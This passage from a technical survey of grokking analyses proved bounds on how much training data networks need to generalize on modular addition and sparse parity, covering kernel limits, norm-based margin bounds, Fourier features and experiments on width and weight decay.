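The kernel method can do at most slightly better than the memorizing learner at any of these fractions. Its loss can fall to half at about 6,160 pairs, or 48% of the table, but nearly all of that improvement could come from the training pairs themselves. The result is therefore stronger than "a constant fraction" suggests, because passing that fraction doesn't mean the method has started to learn the rule.

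However, the theorem covers squared loss, not accuracy. Suppose a method trained on 30% of the table gives the correct answer to each unseen pair a score of 0.01 and every other candidate a score of 0. Its loss on these pairs is 98% of the loss from all-zero scores, which the theorem allows, yet the method answers every unseen pair correctly. The paper conjectures a similar limit for accuracy but does not prove it.

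The kernel method that grokked in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments is not a counterexample, because its measure of similarity changes during training.

Neural networks can escape the limit in the same way. The symmetry in the first step holds throughout training, including with Adam, but the third step assumes fixed features, and a network's features change during training. In the experiments in *Why Do You Grok?*, the network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. Starting with much smaller weights removed the delay between fitting and generalizing, because the network had to grow its weights and learn features before it could fit anything. It also made generalization slower overall.

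The kernel bound therefore helps explain why networks memorize first, but it doesn't give the critical training-set size of a fully trained network. The conference version of *Why Do You Grok?* states that its theory does not determine when a network leaves the kernel regime.

### Small weights and unseen pairs

For networks that have left the kernel regime, *Why Do You Grok?* limits the size of the weights instead of fixing the features. It studies Gromov's two-layer network with a squaring activation and no bias terms. The limit applies to the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute value of any single weight. A thousand weights of 0.1 have an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 but an ordinary (ℓ2) parameter norm of about 3.2.

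The choice of the ℓ∞ norm is motivated by an earlier theorem about AdamW. If full-batch AdamW converges, it ends at a point that satisfies the optimality conditions for minimizing the training loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay. Such a point need not be the best solution.

The main result applies to networks that choose among the p candidate answers. The number of hidden units must be at least 8p and grow in proportion to p. The network must also answer every training pair correctly, with a margin that is large relative to its largest weight. The margin is measured relative to the largest weight because doubling all the weights multiplies every score and margin by 8 without changing any answer.

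If the margin is large enough when the largest weight is scaled to 1, the share of wrong answers over the whole table is at most about

√(p^(5/3) / n),

multiplied by an unknown constant and logarithmic factors. The number of pairs sufficient for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly as p^(5/3), and the fraction of the table shrinks as p^(−1/3). A hand-built Fourier solution has the required margin, so at least one such network exists whatever the training set.

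The formula can't predict a threshold at ordinary moduli. With the constant set to 1 and the logarithms ignored, it allows 45% wrong answers at p = 113 even when the training set is the entire table. Under the same assumptions, it guarantees 95% accuracy from less than the whole table only when p exceeds 20⁶, or 64 million. The theorem describes how the data requirement grows for very large p, not how many pairs a network needs at p = 113.

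The paper also proves that a smaller fraction of the possible examples is enough for a different form of the task, in which the network receives a, b and c and has to indicate whether a + b equals c modulo p. If the network fits its training examples exactly with nearly the smallest possible ℓ∞ norm, it needs about p² of the p³ possible examples, up to a constant and a factor of log³ n.

This is roughly 1/p of all the questions, but it does not mean that 1/p of the addition table is enough. At p = 113, 1/p of the table is 113 pairs, fewer than half the number needed to cover the residues. A random set of 12,769 questions contains only about 113 with the answer yes, and each of the others rules out one candidate for one pair. The logarithmic factor is also very large at this modulus. With a constant of 1, the formula allows a loss 25 times that of an all-zero predictor, even with all 1.44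 million questions.

This second bound does not depend on the network's width. Copying hidden units spreads the same output over more weights, so the smallest possible ℓ∞ norm falls as the network widens, which exactly offsets the extra width in the formula. In Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium model, however, wider networks require more examples. The two results use different forms of regularization, and the actual requirement could still vary with width below the upper bound.

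### Why a limit on the norm favors waves

The hand-built solution shows only that a Fourier network can have small weights. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that small weights lead to Fourier features in a similar network trained on the full table. They look for the network with the largest margin at a fixed norm, which they compute by cubing the ordinary norm of each hidden unit's weights, adding up the results and taking the cube root.

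Each hidden unit has one list of weights for the first operand, one for the second and one for the answers. Split each list into waves, and let u_k, v_k and w_k be the strengths at frequency k. When the phases match, the unit's contribution to the average margin is proportional to

Σ_k u_k v_k w_k,

while its squared norm is the sum of all the squared strengths. If the unit puts a strength of 1 into one frequency in each list, the contribution is 1. If it splits the same squared norm evenly between two frequencies, each strength is about 0.71 and the contribution falls to 2 × 0.71³ ≈ 0.71. With four frequencies it is 0.5. Concentrating on one frequency gives the largest margin for a given norm.

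The network as a whole still needs several frequencies to separate the candidate answers. Morwani and colleagues prove that the best network uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies if it has at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. At p = 113, the 56 waves add up to 56 at the correct answer and −0.5 at every wrong one.

Their trained networks largely matched this description. Almost every unit learned a single frequency when trained with the norm used in the theorem. With the ordinary norm and a different activation function, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a unit's squared strength. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, so the theorem doesn't describe every network that learns addition.

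The theorem gives no critical training-set size because it covers networks trained on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs. On a small training set, a network that memorizes might have the largest margin.

### When the waves survive a small training set

In Yuandong Tian's theory, the waves are peaks of the score that each hidden unit climbs. The climb begins once the output layer has fitted the training answers using random hidden features. For a unit with weights w, the score is

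E(w) = ½ Σ_c (S_c)²,

where S_c adds up, over the training pairs with answer c, how far the unit's output lies above or below its average. A unit that responds in the same way to all pairs with the same answer gets a high score. With the full table and an odd modulus, every local maximum of this score is a wave of a single frequency.

Tian proves that these maxima survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of random training pairs is at least on the order of

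p log(p/δ).

The bound's constant factor is not stated. The proof assumes a two-layer network with squared loss and a squaring activation, weights of fixed length for each hidden unit, and hidden units that learn independently of one another. This independence is only approximate in practice. In an experiment at p = 71, the matrices that should be diagonal under this assumption were diagonal to within 8%.

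No condition on random pairs could be much weaker, except in its constant, because covering every residue also takes a number of pairs proportional to p log p. Tian measured the same growth rate in trained networks.

The theorem also covers other groups, with an extra factor of d² when the features have d dimensions. The smallest features that distinguish all 120 reorderings in S5 have four dimensions, so the factor is 16. If the constant and δ were both 1, the condition would require about 9,200 products, or 64% of the table. Networks have generalized on S5 from 40% of the table, so either the constant is smaller or the condition requires more data than necessary.

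Tian proves how much data is enough for the waves, but not that they disappear just below that amount. His theorem on memorization covers only the case where all the training pairs have the same answer. The best features then respond to individual pairs instead of forming waves. Random training sets almost never have this property, so the theorem illustrates how poor data can favor memorization but does not locate a threshold.

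Having the waves available does not guarantee that a network computes the rule. A separate theorem shows that a suitable collection of waves can reproduce the whole table with 2(p − 1) hidden units, or 224 at p = 113, whereas storing each pair in its own unit would take 12,769. The collection must include enough different waves at every frequency, and the proof allows complex weights. Tian argues that small adjustments later in training let networks with real weights do the same.

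### The bounds at p = 113

The table gives the number of examples in each result. Where the constant is unknown, the last column shows only the leading term, which is not a prediction.

| Result | What it establishes | Growth with p | At p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage count | With fewer random pairs, more than one residue is missing on average | (p/2) ln p | 267 pairs (2.1%) |
| Kernel bound | With fewer pairs, at least half the squared loss remains | About p²/2 | 6,160 pairs (48%) |
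| Small weights, choosing an answer | Enough pairs for a large-margin network to generalize | p^(5/3), times logarithms | Constant unknown; leading term 2,641 pairs (21%) |
| Small weights, yes-or-no questions | Enough questions for a low-norm network to generalize | p², times logarithms | Constant unknown; leading term 12,769 questions (0.9%) |
| Tian's condition | Enough pairs for the waves to remain local maxima | p log p | Constant unknown; leading term 534 pairs (4.2%) |

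The 21% in the third row happens to be close to many measured thresholds, but a constant of 2 would raise it to 41%, and a constant of 5 would require more examples than the full addition table contains.

The growth rates p^(5/3) and p log p are compatible because p^(5/3) is an upper limit for every network with a large enough margin, while p log p concerns the survival of particular features. A better proof might lower the upper limit. From p = 113 to p = 613, p^(5/3) grows about 17-fold and p log p about sevenfold, so experiments over this range could distinguish the two rates.

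*Why Do You Grok?* includes an experiment over this range, with training sets of between 2p^1.5 and 2p^(5/3) pairs, and presents the results as support for the exponent of 5/3. But p^(5/3) grows only 33% more than p^1.5 between the smallest and largest modulus, so the experiment can't determine the exponent very precisely.

### Does training find the solution?

*Why Do You Grok?* proves that networks with small ℓ∞ norms exist and that they generalize. Its abstract also states that gradient descent can find such networks, but the paper supports this with experiments rather than a proof. In the experiments, networks trained on 2p^(5/3) pairs generalized at moduli p from 113 to 433, although the training fraction fell from 41% to 26%. As the theory requires, their largest weights did not grow with the modulus. These runs used a small penalty on the ℓ∞ norm. Without it, a few weights did grow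 with p in the yes-or-no version of the task, though the paper describes them as unimportant.

The paper also argues that, given enough data, gradient descent will eventually find a generalizing solution because it tends to increase the margin. But the theorem it cites concerns the margin relative to the ordinary parameter norm, not the ℓ∞ norm. The theorem also guarantees only that training approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for a maximum margin, and points with smaller margins can meet them too. A complete proof would have to rule out those points or show that they also generalize.

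Researchers disagree about which Fourier solution training finds. Gromov claimed that gradient descent arrives at the weights he had written down by hand, but *Why Do You Grok?* reports that this did not seem to happen in its experiments. A network can learn the rule with a different arrangement of waves, so the disagreement doesn't cast doubt on generalization, but a proof about the hand-built weights may not apply to trained ones.

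Tian's analysis follows training more closely, since each hidden unit increases a known score as it trains. But near the threshold, maxima that generalize can exist alongside others that don't. In the runs at p = 127 described earlier, those with a learning rate too high to learn the rule reached much higher scores than those with lower rates. The waves were still local maxima, but the step size determined whether the network reached one. In such cases, a condition on the number of examples alone can't determine whether the network will generalize.

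*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts how Fourier features emerge one at a time in a two-layer network trained on modular addition. Its inputs are shifted copies of a single list of numbers, so they already encode the circular order that a network with one-hot inputs has to learn. According to the paper, a precise theoretical explanation of how Fourier features emerge in networks is an open problem.

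None of these theorems limits the number of steps an ordinary network needs to learn addition from a random part of the table. At p = 113, the coverage floor is therefore the only proved bound on the threshold within a step budget. The norm-based bounds are closer to the threshold at convergence, but they apply only if training ends at a solution with a small enough norm or a large enough margin. Even very long training may not reach such a solution, because Varma and colleagues' networks with random starting weights often ended with a higher loss than networks started from the rule.

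## Sparse parity: bounds and experiments

The sparse parity task is to predict whether a hidden set of k bits out of n contains an odd number of ones. Networks grok on this task too, and they fail if the training set is too small. Theorists have linked the amount of data a network needs for sparse parity to its size and training time, whereas the proved bounds for modular addition give little information about how long a network has to train.

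### The task

Suppose that n = 5, k = 2 and the hidden positions are 2 and 4. The label is 1 if exactly one of those two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. A learner that knows only that k = 2 starts with ten possible pairs of positions and can rule out every pair that gives a wrong label:

| Input | Label | Pairs of positions that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 1 | 1–2, 1–5, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–5 |
| 00101 | 0 | 1–2, 2–4, 3–5 |
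| 11000 | 1 | 2–4 |

With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible subsets. Identifying one takes about 13.3 bits, and each label provides at most one bit. A wrong subset gives the right label for half of all inputs, so after 20 random examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is 9,879/2²⁰, or about 0.01. In general, the information limit is about k log n examples, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022).

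Researchers measure training-set size for sparse parity in examples, because the fraction of possible inputs is not a useful measure here. For n = 40, there are 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, so 1,000 training examples cover about a billionth of them. Going from n = 20 to n = 40 multiplies the number of inputs by about a million, but it raises the information needed to identify three hidden positions only from about 10 bits to 13.

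### Why gradients reveal so little

A guess that includes two of the three hidden positions still gets only half of all inputs right, because the missing bit is random, so it is no more accurate than a guess that includes none of them. A computer can easily check all 9,880 subsets, but gradient descent works by small improvements, and almost none are available at first.

Barak and colleagues calculated what the first gradient reveals for a single hidden unit whose weights all start at 1. The gradient has one component for each input bit. Averaged over all possible inputs, the components for the hidden bits are larger than the others. For n = 41, their formulas give these sizes:

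| k | Component for a hidden bit | Component for any other bit | Examples at which sampling error equals the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0016 | about 130 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00013 | about 190,000 |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a result from the paper. It estimates how many examples it takes for the random error in a gradient component to shrink to the size of the signal. Separating the hidden bits from the others takes several times as many. The number needed grows as n^(k−1). For k = 4, about 17 examples contain enough information to identify the subset, but identifying it from this unit's first gradient takes hundreds of thousands. For odd k, the signal is zero unless the unit has a suitable bias.

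### What statistical-query bounds limit

A statistical-query algorithm queries the average of a function over all inputs and labels, without access to individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Because different parities are uncorrelated, each answer gives information about only around 1/τ² possible subsets. An algorithm that makes T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be at least on the order of n^k.

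Gradient descent is subject to a similar limit because each gradient is an average over examples. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, derive a bound for a network with P parameters, trained for T steps on m examples, whose gradients contain small worst-case errors. To find every possible subset with a probability above δ, the network must satisfy

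P × T × m > (δ/2) × (number of possible subsets),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound sets no minimum training-set size by itself, since a larger network or longer training can make up for missing data.

The bound is also weak at the sizes used in experiments. With n = 300 and k = 4, there are about 331 million subsets, so the right-hand side is at most 165 million. A network with ten hidden units has about 3,000 parameters, so 100,000 training steps bring P × T to 300 million before any examples are counted. The bound describes how difficulty grows with n and k, but it can't predict a threshold for a small network.

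Methods that use each example exactly can avoid the bound. Gaussian elimination treats every example as an equation modulo 2 and finds the subset from about n examples in about n³ operations. It fails when the labels contain random errors. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49% of the labels at random, and their networks still learned a parity of 3 bits out of 50, so the networks are unlikely to be carrying out a form of Gaussian elimination.

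### Fresh examples and fixed training sets

In most of their experiments, Barak and colleagues drew new examples at every step. A network can't memorize examples it sees only once, and training for longer also gives it more data. With batches of 32, for instance, 100,000 steps use 3.2 million examples. A fixed training set makes memorization possible and allows the number of steps to change without changing the number of examples, so only the fixed-set version has a critical training-set size.

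The researchers trained 15 network designs on fresh examples of parities of 2 to 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs at the best of four learning rates reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. Most networks stayed near 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved quickly. The weights on the hidden bits were already growing during the plateau.

The training times also suggest steady progress. In a million runs of one setup, none finished much sooner than the typical run, whereas a random search would often succeed early. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when trained on different examples. If the networks had needed random noise to carry them over a barrier, as in some models of a first-order transition, those times should have varied widely.

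Barak and colleagues then trained networks with 100 hidden units on fixed training sets. With many examples, training and test error stayed close. The networks grokked at intermediate training-set sizes and did not learn the rule when there were too few examples. Stronger weight decay let them generalize from smaller training sets, but very strong decay prevented them from learning at all.

Weight decay has an especially clear role in these runs because the networks used the hinge loss,

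max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where y is the label written as 1 or −1 and f(x) is the network's score. Once y f(x) is at least 1 for every training example, both the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. Without weight decay, the weights would then stop moving, and no amount of further training could lead to grokking.

Cross-entropy still produces a small gradient after the network has fitted its examples, unless rounding removes it. Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 parity examples without weight decay. The networks grokked when StableMax replaced the softmax, as they did on modular addition.

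Small training sets don't always cause a delay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on about 300 examples learned a parity of 3 bits out of 20 without first memorizing the examples, and reached 100% test accuracy with all three seeds. By contrast, *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that networks trained with ordinary methods went through long plateaus before grokking parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. These tasks have between 79,800 and 230,300 possible subsets of bits, compared with 1,140 for 3 bits out of 20.

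### Width in place of data

Edelman and colleagues prove that a wider network can learn parity from fewer examples. In their main theorem, each hidden unit starts with s of its n input weights at 1 and the rest at 0. If those s inputs include all k bits that determine the parity, the unit can detect the k bits from about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1), because only s bits are candidates.

Lucky units become rarer as s shrinks, so the network needs more units to have a good chance of containing one. For n = 100 and k = 4:

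| Weights that start at 1 (s) | Units per lucky unit, on average | Leading term for the examples it needs, s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 | about 133,000 |
| 21 | 655 | about 9,300 |
| 11 | about 11,900 | about 1,300 |

The full theorem covers any even k. A network with on the order of (n/s)^k hidden units learns the parity with 99% probability from about

(s/k)^(k−1) n² log n

examples, up to a constant that depends on k. If s is a fixed share of n, the width can stay constant as n grows, but the number of examples grows as n^(k+1) log n. If s is constant, the examples grow only as n² log n, but the width grows as n^k. These amounts are sufficient, not necessary, and the proof uses a specially chosen schedule of learning rates and weight decay. A modified form of gradient descent removes the factor of n².

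A smaller experiment supports the idea of lucky units. Edelman and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on a parity of 5 bits out of 50 and kept the five units with the largest final weights. They reset these units to their initial weights and trained them alone. This five-unit network learned quickly, while most networks of the same size with new random weights did not.

The main experiment consisted of about 200,000 runs with ordinary two-layer networks:

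| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Input bits (n) | 50 to 300, in steps of 50 |
| Hidden positions (k) | 3 and 4 |
| Training examples (m) | 100 to 1,000,000 |
| Hidden units | 10 to 100,000 |
| Starting weights | Standard random weights, or two nonzero input weights per unit |
| Training | 100,000 steps with batches of 32 and a weight decay of 0.01 |
| Runs per combination | 50 |
| Success | At least 90% accuracy on 10,000 new inputs |

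Wider networks succeeded more often throughout the grid, and at some training-set sizes the success rate rose from 0% to 100% as width increased. The few exceptions were small, such as a drop from 98% to 96% (one run in 50) for n = 100, k = 4 and 2,000 examples. Starting each unit with only two nonzero weights also reduced the data needed, especially in wide networks.

In the n = 100 result, about 22 bits of information identify the hidden subset, so the 2,000 examples are roughly 90 times the information limit, but still a tiny fraction of the number of possible subsets, 3.9 million. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that the best possible sample size grows as n^(k/2) for k of at least 2, which gives a leading term of 10,000 here. The successful runs don't contradict the conjecture, because the constant is unknown and larger models can often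 learn from fewer examples.

Width had a different effect when every training example was new. Barak and colleagues trained networks with up to 3 million hidden units on parities of 3 bits out of 30, 40 or 50. Beyond a certain width, extra units barely shortened the typical training time, though they made very slow runs less common. Extra width therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce.

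Tuning may partly explain the advantage of wider networks in the grid. Edelman and colleagues chose one learning rate, batch size and weight decay for networks with 10,000 hidden units and used them at every width. Narrow networks might have needed less data with settings tuned for them. The theory and the experiment with lucky units still give good reason to expect wider networks to need less data, whereas experiments on modular tasks have found conflicting effects of model size.

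In parts of the grid, networks began to succeed as the training set grew, failed at larger sizes, and then succeeded again at still larger ones. Training sets larger than the smallest one that works can therefore still fail. Where these changes occurred depended on weight decay. The fixed number of training steps might also matter, since it allows 32,000 passes through 100 examples but only about three through a million.

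### A few units take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, examined what changes inside a network when it groks parity. They used n = 40, k = 3 and 1,000 training examples, about 75 times the information limit. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on five seeds, using a weight decay of 0.01.

To find the units that determined the network's answers, they removed as many units as possible without changing any answer, starting with those with the smallest weights. Before grokking, the answers depended on a large part of the network. Afterward, six units were enough to produce the same answers in three of the runs, and eight were enough in the other two. The weights of these units started to grow rapidly shortly before test accuracy rose, while those of the other units slowly shrank.

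Eight units can compute the parity of three bits if each responds to a different one of the eight possible combinations. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-unit version and suspect that their networks learned something similar. A four-unit solution exists, but the networks did not find it. Experiments with k = 4, and with a tenth of the weight decay, followed the same pattern.

These results fit the idea that the rule takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity, while memorization takes up more with every example. The same small circuit could handle a million examples as well as 1,000. But Merrill and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so their experiment can't show the size at which the rule starts to need less capacity than memorization.

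A network can also generalize without concentrating the rule in a few units. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested a training method that spreads the computation more evenly across units. With about 2,000 examples, a measure of this evenness rose from 0.15 to 0.96, and test accuracy stayed at 100%. With about 300 examples, accuracy fell slightly, to 98.8%.

### A proved gap between kernels and regularized networks

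Kernel methods predict from similarities between inputs, and these similarities are nearly useless for parity. With n = 40 and 1,000 random training examples, a new input typically differs from the closest example in about ten bits. For k = 3, copying that example's label would be right only about 55% of the time. Edelman and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed kernel needs on the order of n^k examples to reach a low squared error.

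In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove a gap between a kernel and a regularized network on a task closely related to 2-bit parity. Each input has d coordinates. The first two are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) in one class and (0, 1) or (0, −1) in the other. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random bits unrelated to the class. Rotating the first two coordinates by 45° and rescaling them turns the four points into the four combinations of two bits, and the class becomes the parity of those bits.

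They compare two learners based on the same two-layer network:

- The kernel method keeps the network's initial features fixed. Until it has on the order of d² examples, it misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs.
- The regularized network has the weights that minimize its training loss plus a weak weight decay penalty. With m examples, its error rate is at most on the order of √(d/m), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for any fixed error rate.

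For d = 1,000, the leading terms are a million examples for the kernel and 1,000 for the network, although the constants are unknown. Four hidden units that respond only to the first two coordinates can separate the classes with small weights. The kernel can't concentrate on those coordinates and instead fits the training examples with many random features, most of which respond to the irrelevant bits.

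This result concerns classification errors, unlike the kernel bound for modular addition, which covers only squared loss. However, it applies to the best solution to the regularized problem and doesn't prove that ordinary training finds it. Wei and colleagues prove that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches the best solution in a reasonable number of steps if the network is infinitely wide. Barak and colleagues describe a later proof by Telgarsky that training can learn 2-bit parity from a number of examples proportional to n, but it requires about n^n hidden units, or about 10⁶⁴ for n = 40.

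### How the threshold compares with modular arithmetic

Networks on both tasks can memorize first and generalize much later, and the delay grows as the training set approaches the smallest workable size. Edelman and colleagues found that median training time increased near the edge of the region where training succeeded. Moderate weight decay helps on both tasks, but very strong decay prevents learning. Fixed kernels also need far more examples than networks whose features can change.

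The reasons why a training set can be too small are different:

| | Modular addition | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 12,769 at p = 113 | About 1.1 trillion at n = 40 |
| What the network has to discover | How the residues are arranged | Which k bits matter |
| Simple lower limit on the data | Almost every residue must appear in a training pair | The labels must carry enough bits to identify the subset |
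| Accuracy of random guessing | About 1% at p = 113 | 50% |

Each sparse parity example contains a value for every bit, whereas a training pair in modular addition contains only two of the p residues. The difficulty in parity is ignoring the n − k irrelevant bits, each of which adds another way to fit the training labels by accident.

A large parity problem also has too many possible inputs to list in a table. Any practical training set leaves nearly all of them unseen, so test accuracy has to be estimated from a sample. Merrill and colleagues used a test set of 100 inputs, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points when the true accuracy is 90%.

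Partial generalization is easier on modular addition than on sparse parity. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on addition, its test accuracy before grokking matched the share of test pairs (a, b) whose swapped pair (b, a) was in the training set. On division, where order matters, accuracy before grokking was close to zero. Random parity examples rarely have such a partner, because a new input usually differs from every training example in many positions.

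These parity experiments don't measure the threshold at convergence, but a rough calculation suggests that it lies above the information limit. With n = 40, k = 3 and 20 random examples, there are fewer examples than input bits, so a linear function can almost always give each example its correct score of 1 or −1, though it predicts new labels at close to chance. Two hidden units can compute this function with a total squared norm of about 4, while the four-unit parity solution described by Merrill and colleagues needs about 18 when its layers are scaled to minimize the norm.

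With 20 examples, weight decay would therefore favor the linear function over this parity solution, even though the examples are almost certainly enough to identify the subset. A parity network with smaller weights may exist, which would narrow the difference in weight size. As the training set grows, the linear function needs larger weights, and with many more than 80 examples it can almost never fit all the labels. An experimenter could test this by taking networks that have already learned the hidden subset and retraining them on smaller training sets, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition.
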